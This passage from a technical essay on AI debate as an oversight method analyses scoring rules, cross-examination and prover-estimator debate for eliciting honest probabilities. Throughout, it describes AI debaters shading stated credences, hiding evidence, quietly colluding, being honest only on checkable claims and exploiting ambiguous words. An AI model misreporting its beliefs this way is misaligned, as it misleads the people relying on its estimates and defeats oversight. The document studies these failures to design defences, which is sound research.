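Known outcomes can test a probe or a fresh copy, and the city can also use them to reward the debaters themselves. A debater that knows its side, and knows the council will see its number, then loses something by shading. The procedure has four steps:

1. The city breaks the question into factual claims that it will be able to check. For the congestion charge, these might cover rush-hour traffic, bus journey times and spending in city-centre shops.
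2. Pro and Con each hand over a sealed probability for every claim before either has argued.
3. The city opens the numbers, the models debate and the council gives its verdict.
4. Once the city learns whether a claim was true, it adds an accuracy score to each debater's verdict reward.

The council sees the debaters' stated credences before it votes, so each debater still shifts its number slightly toward its own side. With an accuracy weight L of 10 and the slope of 0.4 used earlier, Pro states 0.32 and Con states 0.28 when both have a credence of 0.30. Taking two votes, as in the coin-toss design, would prevent this remaining distortion.

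### Separate scores make easy claims attractive

The obvious way to reward accuracy is to give each debater L times its own Brier score. An honest debater's expected score, before it is multiplied by L, is 0.79 for a claim with a probability of 0.30 but 0.98 for one with a probability of 0.02.

Suppose someone proposes replacing the claim that traffic will fall by at least 15% with the claim that it will fall by at least 60%, which both debaters consider 2% likely. With L = 10, each debater expects to gain 1.9 from the swap, almost twice the reward for winning the verdict. Neither has a reason to object, and the council gets two accurate probabilities for a claim it didn't need to assess.

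Young, in *Scoring Rules*, points out that average Brier scores similarly encourage human forecasters to answer only questions they know more about than usual. These averages also make forecasters hard to compare, since some may have answered easier questions.

Separate scores have another weakness when the debaters sincerely disagree. Suppose Pro's credence is 0.50 and Con's is 0.10. If both report honestly, their Brier scores add up to 0.94 when the claim is true and 1.74 when it is false. If both state 0.30 instead, the totals are 1.02 and 1.82, so together they gain 0.08 whether the claim is true or false.

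*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) explains that a guaranteed joint gain like this exists under every strictly proper scoring rule whenever the experts don't all agree. The council would see agreement where there was a real dispute. Sealing makes this harder to arrange, but two copies of a model that trained together might learn to do it without exchanging a message.

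### Paying the difference between the scores

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. With two debaters, each earns its own score minus its opponent's. Writing S_P and S_C for the scores of Pro and Con, two lines show why this works:

(S_P − S_C) + (S_C − S_P) = 0

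E[S_P − S_C] = E[S_P] − E[S_C]

The first line says that the payments always cancel, so the total reward is just the verdict reward. In the second, E stands for the average that Pro expects. Pro can't change Con's sealed number, so it can raise its payment only by raising E[S_P]. The Brier score is proper, so Pro does that by stating its credence. (If the number also affects the verdict, Pro still has that separate reason to shade.)

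Suppose Pro states 0.50, Con states 0.10, and the claim turns out to be false. Pro scores 0.75 and Con scores 0.99, so Pro transfers the difference, 0.24, to Con. If the claim had turned out to be true, Pro would still have scored 0.75, but Con would have scored 0.19 and transferred 0.56 to Pro.

Easy claims no longer pay. If the true probability of a claim is p, part of the expected penalty, p(1 − p), is the same for every forecaster, as *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) points out. It therefore disappears from the difference between two scores, and Pro expects

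(r_C − p)² − (r_P − p)²

where r_P and r_C are the numbers that Pro and Con state. Swapping a hard claim for an easy one gains neither debater anything if both are honest and equally well informed.

Subtraction matters here because other ways of keeping the total constant can reward lying. The city might, for instance, divide a fixed sum between the debaters in proportion to their scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a forecaster has a credence of 0.50 and its opponent states 1. The forecaster expects 71% of the sum if it honestly states 0.50, but 74% if it states 0.80. The combined score depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives one outcome more weight than the other.

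Witkowski and colleagues also prove that a scheme for two forecasters must score them by the difference between two proper scores, up to a constant, if it meets four conditions. The scheme has a constant total, treats the forecasters alike, varies smoothly with the probabilities they report, and always strictly rewards honesty.

Transferring the difference doesn't reduce shading, however, because Pro's own score has the same weight as before. Pro still states 0.32 when L = 10. The scheme also removes one reason for restraint. Under separate scores, both debaters lost when both shaded. Now, if they shade equally far from a shared credence, the expected transfer between them is zero. In the example above, with a shared credence of 0.30, Pro has a 70% chance of losing 0.24 and a 30% chance of gaining 0.56, which cancel out in expectation.

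Because the total is constant, two debaters cannot profit together by coordinating their numbers, but with more debaters, two could profit at the expense of a third. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) proves that under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, forecasters who disagree can make a guaranteed joint gain if their group includes at least two of the players but not all of them.

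### Profiting from the opponent's ignorance

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, generalise the rule to forecasters who stake different amounts. One property they want in a scheme is that when a player changes its report and expects to earn more, no other player expects to earn more as a result. That is reasonable for a bet, but in a debate it gives each side a reason to keep the other misinformed, which is why Con withheld its study from Pro in the earlier example.

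Sealing the numbers before the arguments removes Con's motive to hide the study, but the sealed numbers have to cover every claim that the arguments might bear on. Suppose the same two models will debate parking fees next month, and Con knows of a flaw in the traffic model that Pro relies on for both topics. Explaining the flaw now would help Con win this verdict but improve Pro's sealed numbers next month. If L is large, Con may do better by not mentioning the flaw. The city can prevent this by collecting the numbers for both debates at the start, or by running the next debate with fresh copies of the debaters that have not seen this one.

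Numbers that the debaters revise after hearing the arguments need a different payment. The city could compare each revised number with a sealed one from a non-debating model, paying the debater its Brier score minus that model's. If the non-debating model states m and the true probability is p, a debater that states r expects

(m − p)² − (r − p)²

Con gains nothing from Pro's mistakes under this rule, so it has no reason to hide the study. The total of their scores is no longer constant, because both debaters gain from claims that the non-debating model gets wrong. This shared incentive is much less harmful than an incentive to choose easy claims, because it would direct the debate towards the errors a council most needs to hear about. This is reasoning from the formula and assumes that the debaters can't influence m.

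### Prizes for the better score

The city might prefer to give a single bonus to whichever debater has the better accuracy score. This would keep the total constant, but it would reward exaggeration. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than its credence.

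Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters whose credences in an event are 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the one at 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it instead reports more than 0.9, it wins if the event happens, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 80%.

Competing for the bonus would push Pro and Con to state a credence of 0 or 1. Suppose both have a credence of 0.30 and the bonus is their only reward. If Pro states 0.30, Con can state 0.29 and win 70% of the time. Pro would then do better with 0.28, and so on until both state 0. Neither would move back up from there, because it would then win only 30% of the time, compared with half the time when they tie. The council would learn that both models think the claim will probably prove false, but it wouldn't learn their actual credences.

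Competitors behave strategically in practice. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games, run by the data science platform Kaggle. He had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

Scoring debaters on more claims doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to misreport their credences. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead can have an incentive to move its forecasts towards its rivals', however many events there are.

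For example, suppose one forecaster knows that each of ten events has a 90% chance, while its rival states 50% for all of them. If the better forecaster honestly states 90%, it wins when at least eight of the events happen and ties when exactly seven do. If it states 70% instead, it wins when at least seven happen. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins about 96% of the time by being honest and about 99% by hedging. The hedged forecasts are less accurate on average, but they protect its lead when fewer events happen than expected.

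Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants stay roughly honest when each thinks it has a chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's reports and the events. Two copies of a model that have read the same evidence can predict each other's reports well, so a city can't rely on this result.

Witkowski and colleagues' remedy is to award the prize by lottery. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

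½ + ½ × (own score − other's score)

In the earlier case, where Pro scores 0.75 and Con 0.99, Con would win the prize with probability 0.62 and Pro with 0.38. Each debater's chance of winning rises linearly with its own score, so honesty is again its best strategy. Some randomness is unavoidable because no deterministic contest for a single prize can always make honesty strictly best.

One proposal for scoring many independent claims is to hold a lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The more accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of claims grows.

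A trainer who can assign any numerical reward does not need a lottery and can use the difference in scores as the reward. But a developer could still introduce a rank prize by accident. If the developer trains several debaters this way and keeps only the one with the best accuracy record, that selection still favours models that exaggerate or hedge in whatever way tops the ranking.

### When the city checks only some claims

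Checking a claim takes time and money, so the city may never check most of them. If it checks each claim with probability q, a debater expects to receive only a fraction q of the accuracy payment, and its best number becomes

r = p + V·W′(r) / (2qL)

With V = 1, a slope of 0.4 and L = 10, Pro shades by 0.02 if the city checks every claim. If the city checks one claim in ten, the effective weight is only 1 and the shading returns to 0.20. Pro then states 0.50 and Con states 0.10, the same as before the city raised the weight.

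The city can compensate by multiplying the rewards by ten on the claims it does check. That restores the average incentive but makes individual rewards erratic. When Pro states 0.50, Con states 0.10 and the claim proves false, Con would gain 24 from Pro if the city checked the claim, and nothing if it didn't. Winning the verdict is worth only 1. A model trained on such rewards would need many more debates to learn which stated probabilities earn the most.

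It also matters how the city chooses what to check. *Forecaster’s Dilemma* (2015) remarks that the public often evaluates forecasts only after an extreme event, especially one that forecasters failed to predict. Suppose the claim is that the charge will close at least fifty shops. If the shops close, the city will certainly look up the forecasts, but otherwise there is only a one in five chance that anyone will. Let a be the chance of a check if the claim is true and b the chance if it is false. A debater with a credence of p then does best by stating

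a·p / [a·p + b·(1 − p)]

With p = 0.30, a = 1 and b = 0.2, that comes to 0.68. The debater would more than double its number even if the council never saw it before voting, because it is penalized more for failing to predict a disaster than for raising a false alarm. The city should therefore choose at random which claims to check before anyone knows the outcomes, and then check those claims whatever happens.

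Some claims are hard to score this way because the city can check them only if it adopts the charge. In the online discussion of *Conditional prediction with zero sum training*, a commenter points out that a forecaster could falsely predict that the best option will end in disaster. Nobody would then take that option, so the prediction would go untested. Con could do the same by stating a credence of 0.02 in the traffic claim. But if Pro exaggerates and persuades the city, the city adopts the charge and checks the claim by counting cars.

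Hudson deals with false warnings by having the decision-maker act on the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster is too pessimistic about the best option, another can forecast it honestly, get it adopted and gain the difference in scores. When all the forecasters share the same information, in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best option and receives an honest forecast for it.

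Hudson also tested rewarding models for the difference between their accuracy scores, using a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models rewarded only for their own accuracy learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the benefit to the decision-maker levelled off. When models were rewarded for the difference in scores, both accuracy and the benefit to the decision-maker kept improving.

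Those models had nothing to gain from a verdict. If the council always believed the higher of the two numbers, Con could no longer lower the council's estimate and would have little reason to shade, but Pro could raise the estimate unopposed. Pro would face a penalty for this whenever the council adopted the charge, so the rule could work if L were large enough. Neither Hudson's proof nor the simulation covers that case.

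### Who chooses the claims

Under difference payments, a debater gains nothing from easy claims but can still gain from claims its opponent gets wrong. If Con knows how many parking permits the city issued last year and Pro doesn't, Con has an incentive to get that number on the list whether or not it matters to the decision. Each side also has an incentive to include claims that sound good for its case, since the list influences what the council thinks about.

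A debater might also avoid precise claims. In its speeches, Pro can promise "substantially lighter traffic", which nobody can score. People dislike being scored, and according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had to promise anonymity to persuade wary professionals to join his study of expert predictions.

The city should therefore write the list of claims itself, or have a non-debating model write it, and require both debaters to answer every claim. Debaters could still propose additions, which is useful when they know the subject better than the city does. To discourage them from adding many trivial claims, the city could weight each claim by how much councillors say it would affect their votes.

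A long list of claims can also contain less information than it seems to. If forty claims about traffic on forty streets all depend on whether drivers respond to prices, checking them amounts to testing one belief forty times. Witkowski and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every event is a copy of the first and no contest can reliably identify the better forecaster. Debaters could also multiply their payment by proposing many versions of a claim on which they have an advantage. The city can prevent this by fixing a total weight for each topic and dividing it among the related claims.

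### The three questions for each payment rule

The answers to the three questions depend on how the city pays for accuracy and when it collects the numbers:

| Payment for accuracy | Reason to shade? | Constant total? | Motive to expose errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Brier scores | If the council sees the numbers before the verdict | No | Yes, but both sides gain from easy claims |
| Difference in scores, sealed before the arguments | If the council sees the numbers before the verdict | Yes | Yes |
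| Difference in scores, revised after the arguments | If the council sees the numbers before the verdict | Yes | Weaker, because correcting the opponent is costly |
| Bonus for the better score, sealed before the arguments | Yes, even if the council never sees the numbers | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that outcomes don't affect which claims the city checks. The second rule is the best of the four, but a debater can still shade its reported credences to influence the verdict. The city can limit this with a large enough qL.

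### Calibration in cooperative debates

Researchers have begun to train models to state calibrated confidence during multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The models all try to reach the right answer, and none has a side to defend.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, ran five-round debates among five copies of a small model, either Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Each copy gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. In training, a model earned one reward for being right and another based on the logarithm of the confidence it had placed on the correct answer, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

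The models were trained on four sets of questions and also tested on two held-out sets, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Another version was trained only to pick the best answer from the group, to measure how much the confidence reward contributed. Both trained versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

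| Model and question set | Majority vote, no debate | Trained without confidence | Trained with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | 33.5 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 83.2 | 83.2 | 85.4 |

The improvement carried over to new questions, but in three of the four rows the confidence reward added less than one percentage point to what the other training had achieved. The table measures the accuracy of the group's answers, which could improve while its members' stated confidence on the new questions remained badly calibrated.

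Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, corrected models' confidence afterwards instead of training it. They asked models for their confidence on a separate set of questions, compared it with how often the answers were right, and fitted a curve to convert stated confidence into expected accuracy. The models then debated with the corrected numbers.

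On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.3% when they debated without stating confidence and 83.1% when they debated with corrected confidence. Llama alone scored 82.0%, so much of the gain came from debate no longer pulling the pair below the better model's own score. Another method, which forced one model to oppose the other's answer, scored 74.7%. Lin and Hooi noticed that the opposing model gave wrong answers even to questions it had originally got right.

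A correction curve would be much less reliable for advocates. The curve describes how a model overstates its confidence when it has nothing to gain from doing so, and a debater could adjust to it. If Pro learned that the city converts a stated 0.50 into 0.30, it would state a higher number. Zhu and colleagues' rewards are closer to what the city needs, but their models never had to choose between giving an accurate number and giving one that would help them win.

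### Claims that nobody will check

The city most wants honest estimates on questions it can't check, such as whether traffic would have fallen without the charge or how the charge will affect health in forty years. Accuracy payments give a debater no direct reason to be honest about these questions, since it can again give any number without changing what it is paid.

One way to extend the incentive to unchecked claims is to hide which claims the city will check, so the debater has to treat them all as equally likely to be checked. This works for two similar claims about bus journeys, one of which the city will secretly measure, but not for claims about health in forty years, because a capable model can predict that no result will arrive before its training ends.

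For claims like that, the city has to hope that training on checkable claims creates a general habit of honesty. That is plausible if the model learns a single way of stating probabilities for all claims. But a model could also learn to be accurate on short-term measurable claims and persuasive on all others, which would earn it more reward. Zhu and colleagues' results can't show which is more likely, because every question they used had a known answer.

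A debater's skill may also carry over to new questions when its honesty does not. According to Witkowski and colleagues, it is well established that people who forecast well on past questions tend to do well on future ones. A debater with a good record on traffic may therefore have a well-informed credence about long-term health, yet still slightly misstate it to the council.

The city can measure that shading without knowing which claims are true. It can give many fresh copies of the model the same evidence, assign half to each side, and ask them all about checkable and uncheckable claims under the usual debate rewards. If the average answers from Pro and Con are 0.32 and 0.28 on checkable claims but 0.50 and 0.10 on uncheckable ones, the accuracy rewards have taught the model to be careful only on claims that someone will check. A small gap on both kinds would be encouraging, but all the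 copies could still share the same error.

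## Cross-examining a stated probability

A judge needs to know the outcome to score a probability for accuracy, but can catch some misleading probabilities without it. If Pro states 0.60 for the traffic claim and its answers to related questions imply 0.45, the stated probability and those answers can't all be right, whatever happens to traffic. In cross-examination, the related questions go to copies of the debater that don't know how the debate has gone, which makes it harder to tailor the answers.

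### A debater that changes its meaning

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI ran debates between people in late 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem and the other defended a wrong one, before a judge who didn't know the answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then made the debaters focus on one narrow claim at a time, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. In one debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement increases only if it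 means the ice alone, but the water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. An honest opponent could explain the trick, but this didn't work reliably when arguments were limited to 250 characters.

The team's solution was to question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment it wrote the claim. The opponent asks the copy what "the iceberg" means and can quote the answer to the judge. If the copy says it means the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from there to the spill. If it says ice and air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. (Nobody can copy a person, so the team proposed that human debaters go back and replay the debate when an answer surprised their opponent.)

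Barnes and colleagues also proved that cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP when the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

### Questioning the 0.60

Suppose Pro tells the council that the traffic claim has a probability of 0.60. Con puts three questions to separate copies of Pro:

| Question | Answer |
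|---|---|
| How likely is it that many drivers will switch to public transport? | 0.5 |
| If they do, how likely is traffic to fall by at least 15%? | 0.7 |
| If they don't, how likely is traffic to fall by at least 15%? | 0.2 |

The overall probability has to be the average of the last two answers, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

Con can show the judge the gap of 0.15. If Pro were willing to bet at its own numbers, the gap would also cost it money. Con could sell Pro a £60 ticket that pays £100 if the traffic claim comes true, then buy three tickets from Pro at Pro's other prices: one for £70 that pays £100 if the traffic claim comes true, with a refund if drivers don't switch; one for £20 with the same payout, but with a refund if they do switch; and one for £25 that pays £50 if they switch. Con would finish £15 ahead whatever happened.

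The gap doesn't show which number is wrong, and 0.45 need not be Pro's credence, which is still 0.30 in this example. The copies know they are arguing for the charge, so they too have a reason to skew their answers.

Pro's copies could even skew their answers consistently. Suppose Pro's actual probabilities are 0.30 that many drivers will switch, 0.65 that the traffic claim is true if they do, and 0.15 that it is true if they don't. Together these imply a probability of 0.30 for the traffic claim. If the copies instead answer 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, their answers imply exactly 0.60, so Con can't show a gap between that and a stated probability of 0.60.

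The copies would have to keep their misstated probabilities consistent without consulting each other. If Pro added 0.15 to every number, it would state 0.45 for the traffic claim, while its copies' answers would imply 0.525. But training could teach a debater a better strategy, such as answering every question as a sincere supporter of the charge would. Its answers would then be consistent but still misstate its credence.

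For probabilities, the city should save the copies just before Pro states its number, because a copy that remembers stating 0.60 can work backwards to answers that fit. Barnes and colleagues save them just after the debater writes a claim, which is the right time to ask what its words meant. If the city saved the copies before Pro had a side, they would have no reason to slant their answers, but that amounts to asking for the probabilities before the coin toss.

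Even consistent shading gives Con more to attack. To support its 0.60, Pro has to say that many drivers will probably switch, and Con may have a survey of drivers that suggests otherwise.

### How consistent models are when nothing is at stake

A gap is evidence of shading only if honest models rarely produce one. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier models on the rule used in the traffic example. In one type of problem, a model read several news sources' reports on a claim, along with each source's track record. In separate conversations, it gave the probability that the claim was true, the probability that one source was careful, the probability of the claim if that source was careful, and the probability of the claim if it was careless.

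The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Potash measures gaps mainly in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, the gap between 0.60 and 0.45 is 0.61. Gaps of more than 0.5 were rare for the best two models but common for several others:

| Model | Gaps above 0.5, out of 130 |
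|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 |

A gap as large as the one Con found would be suspicious if Pro were GPT-6.1 Sol, but the council should expect gaps that large about a quarter of the time from Claude Haiku 5.5, even when it has no incentive to distort its answers.

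Asking the same questions in different words helps separate noise from real inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but Gemini's persisted across three wordings, while GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, which would average out over repeated questions.

Within every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the implied probability went with larger errors, so a gap is a reason to distrust the direct answer even when the model is honest. But the council shouldn't automatically replace 0.60 with 0.45. When Gemini's gaps were large, the implied probability was usually closer to the truth than the direct answer. For Haiku and DeepSeek, though, the direct answer had the smaller error on average.

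Forecasts of real events seem to be less consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it separately about events and their opposites. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the mean squared error was 0.047, which corresponds to missing 1 by about 0.2. Some of the error may have arisen because each question led the model to different news. A city could rule that out by giving every copy the same evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on easier checks, such as not giving bitcoin a higher chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000.

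Making a debater more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of check, including the one in the traffic example, and found that more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when they adjusted a forecaster's answers to pass particular checks, the answers did no better on the other checks and were no more accurate.

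Yuan and colleagues found that a language model with no special training could remove every inconsistency they measured, but this made the Brier score about 4% worse. When they trained a model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them, rewarding it for both accuracy and consistency, the Brier score improved by 9.3% and the inconsistencies fell by 82–90%.

Training a model only for accuracy may also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its inconsistencies, even though the training didn't target them. If this carries over to debaters, the city should reward accuracy wherever it can check a claim, and use cross-examination to look for remaining problems.

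### Quoting the worst of ten answers

Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it prefers. This makes sense for questions about what a word means, because a debater that had one meaning in mind should give the same answer every time. For probabilities, the same procedure would penalize an honest debater for small random variations in its answers.

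Suppose Pro honestly states 0.30, and its copies' answers to three questions average 0.30, 0.65 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten answers to a question will typically be about 0.08 below the average. Con could quote the lowest answer to each question, 0.22, 0.57 and 0.07, which together imply 0.18, and accuse Pro of exaggerating by 0.12.

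If Con had to quote the average of all ten answers, the standard deviation of each number would fall to about 0.016 and most of the false gap would disappear. The judge should also ignore small gaps. Paleka and colleagues, for instance, count a check as failed only when the inconsistency is at least as serious as assigning probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to two opposite outcomes.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

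Cross-examination can expose a debater that is hiding what it knows, but some misleading arguments contain a mistake that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, the product of two very large prime numbers. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, until almost any claim the judge checks turns out to be true.

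Pro could do something similar by dividing its traffic forecast into 100 forecasts for individual streets. Con may know from other cities that the total is far too optimistic but not know which street forecasts are wrong. Cross-examining Pro won't help, because Pro doesn't know either. Its copies can honestly and consistently say that any particular forecast is probably right.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments sometimes look the same. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and they had no general solution.

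### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for this situation. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the mistake in Alice's argument. He only has to give reasonable probabilities for where it might be. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true, and Bob states its probability. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random yes or no drawn using Bob's probability.
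2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few smaller ones that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the smaller claims.
4. If Alice said "too high", she gains Bob's old number minus the number that his new probabilities imply, and Bob loses the same amount. If she said "too low", the signs are reversed. (The actual payment uses a random draw from Bob's probabilities, but this is its average.)
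5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, the judge settles it, and 1 (true) or 0 (false) replaces Bob's new number in the payment.

Step 4 turns the check from the traffic example into a reward. If Bob says 0.60 and his later numbers imply 0.45, Alice gains 0.15, before any weighting, for having said "too high". She has to choose a direction before she sees the later numbers, so she gains only if she can predict Bob's error.

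Suppose Alice claims that ten steps all hold, and both debaters know that exactly one step is false but not which one. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each step 0.9. If Alice picks a step and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average, she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

Bob needs to be able to say that exactly one step is false. If he could only give each step 0.9 independently, his numbers would imply a probability of 0.35 that all ten hold, although he knows they don't. Barnes and Christiano met the same problem in their debates and dealt with it by letting debaters make one probability conditional on another answer.

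### The stability assumption

Bob's way of beating a false argument could also defeat a true one. If a true conclusion depends on ten steps, a dishonest Bob can give each step 0.9, claim that one must be wrong, and be only slightly inaccurate about each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. If Bob's probability for each smaller claim is wrong by at most ε, the chance of getting the wrong answer to the larger claim must be at most

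ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 12 similar cities cut their traffic, and eight did. Reversing two of those eight results at random would leave six, which is not a majority. Each of the eight has a one in four chance of being reversed, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead needs ten steps all to hold, reversing one at random is enough to make it false. Each step has a one in ten chance of being reversed, so ρ is 10.

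Payments grow by a factor of ρ in each round, which stops Bob from hiding a large error among many small ones. If ρ is 4 and Bob's probability for a claim is wrong by 0.20, he can stay consistent only by getting at least one smaller claim wrong by 0.05 or more. Alice picks that claim, and the next payment counts four times as much. Bob can keep passing the error down to smaller claims, but it reduces his payment when the judge settles the last one.

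The main theorem has two parts, for a debate with d rounds of splitting:

- If Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim and her argument is stable, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by telling the truth, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of main claims she answers correctly.

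Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, if training gives Bob enough time to adapt to her strategy. Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's, and the bound on how much more rises steeply with the number of smaller claims she splits each claim into. Splitting a claim into ten parts instead of three raises the bound by a factor of about seven million, so the guarantee is practical only when Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

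The original 2025 proof contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### Criticism and a first test

An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, but Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. The protocol may therefore reject true claims supported only by fragile arguments. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes praised the technical work but objected that the stability assumption excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also thought that the protocol didn't solve the examples that had led her to describe obfuscated arguments.

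Her comment was about the original definition. The corrected definition allows an argument that needs every step, but ρ then equals the number of steps, and the guarantee is no stronger than if Bob picked steps to check at random. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence, but leave open how often claims do. Traffic records from many cities might qualify, unless the same consultants produced them all by the same method.

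Since the judge can't check next year's traffic, a debate about the congestion charge would have to end on something checkable, such as the contents of a report on another city. Bob is therefore rewarded for predicting what the judge would conclude from such evidence, which may differ from his credence in the traffic claim. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post warned that if people misjudge certain kinds of claim, Alice can steer the debate towards those claims. Irving agreed that this was a big issue.

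*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports what it calls the first test of the protocol with trained language models. Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debated questions about long passages. The estimator's calibration never reliably improved, and in a sample debate all its probabilities were close to 0.5. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the larger one they were meant to support.

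Guan and Hou say the failure doesn't refute the theory, and attribute it to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the models learn in training. The failure is probably weak evidence about frontier models, since models this small struggled even to break a claim down sensibly. Guan and Hou also changed the rewards by training the estimator only for accuracy, so it no longer gained whatever the prover lost.

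### Whether cross-examination rewards vague numbers

Ordinary cross-examination stays zero-sum if rewards depend only on the verdict. If the city adds a penalty for inconsistency, it can keep the total reward constant by awarding the penalty to the opponent. Con then has a strong motive to expose inconsistencies in Pro's probabilities, though it may pursue ones that are only noise instead of looking for better evidence about traffic. Pro still has a reason to shade its probabilities if it can shade its related answers to match.

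Training might also be unstable. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, because each debater does better if it coordinates with its own copies but stays unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy.

A debater can most easily avoid contradicting itself by answering vaguely. If Pro says the probability is "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7", an implied probability of 0.45 doesn't contradict it. Barnes and colleagues recognised that evasive answers could defeat cross-examination. They hoped the opponent could quote those answers to the judge, so that a debater that refused to commit to a claim couldn't later rely on it.

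The city can require a single number, but a debater could then answer 0.5 to every question. Those answers pass the check in the traffic example, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and they give a claim and its opposite a total of 1. They also make the charge look better than Pro's actual credence of 0.30 would. Con could catch this by asking for the probability that drivers switch and traffic falls by at least 15%. Pro's other answers imply 0.25, so another 0.5 would be inconsistent.

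Prover-estimator debate discourages vague numbers more directly, because Alice gains whenever she can tell whether a careless 0.5 is too high or too low. An accuracy score also discourages them on claims that can be checked. On claims that nobody will check, Pro risks little by giving vague but consistent answers, unless the judge penalizes vagueness.

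## Whether taking a side changes stated probabilities

Accuracy scores and cross-examination both target a debater that believes one number and states another. They can't help if arguing for the charge has changed what Pro believes. Suppose taking a side moves a debater's credence by an amount b towards that side. If p is the credence Pro had before it knew its side, its best number is now

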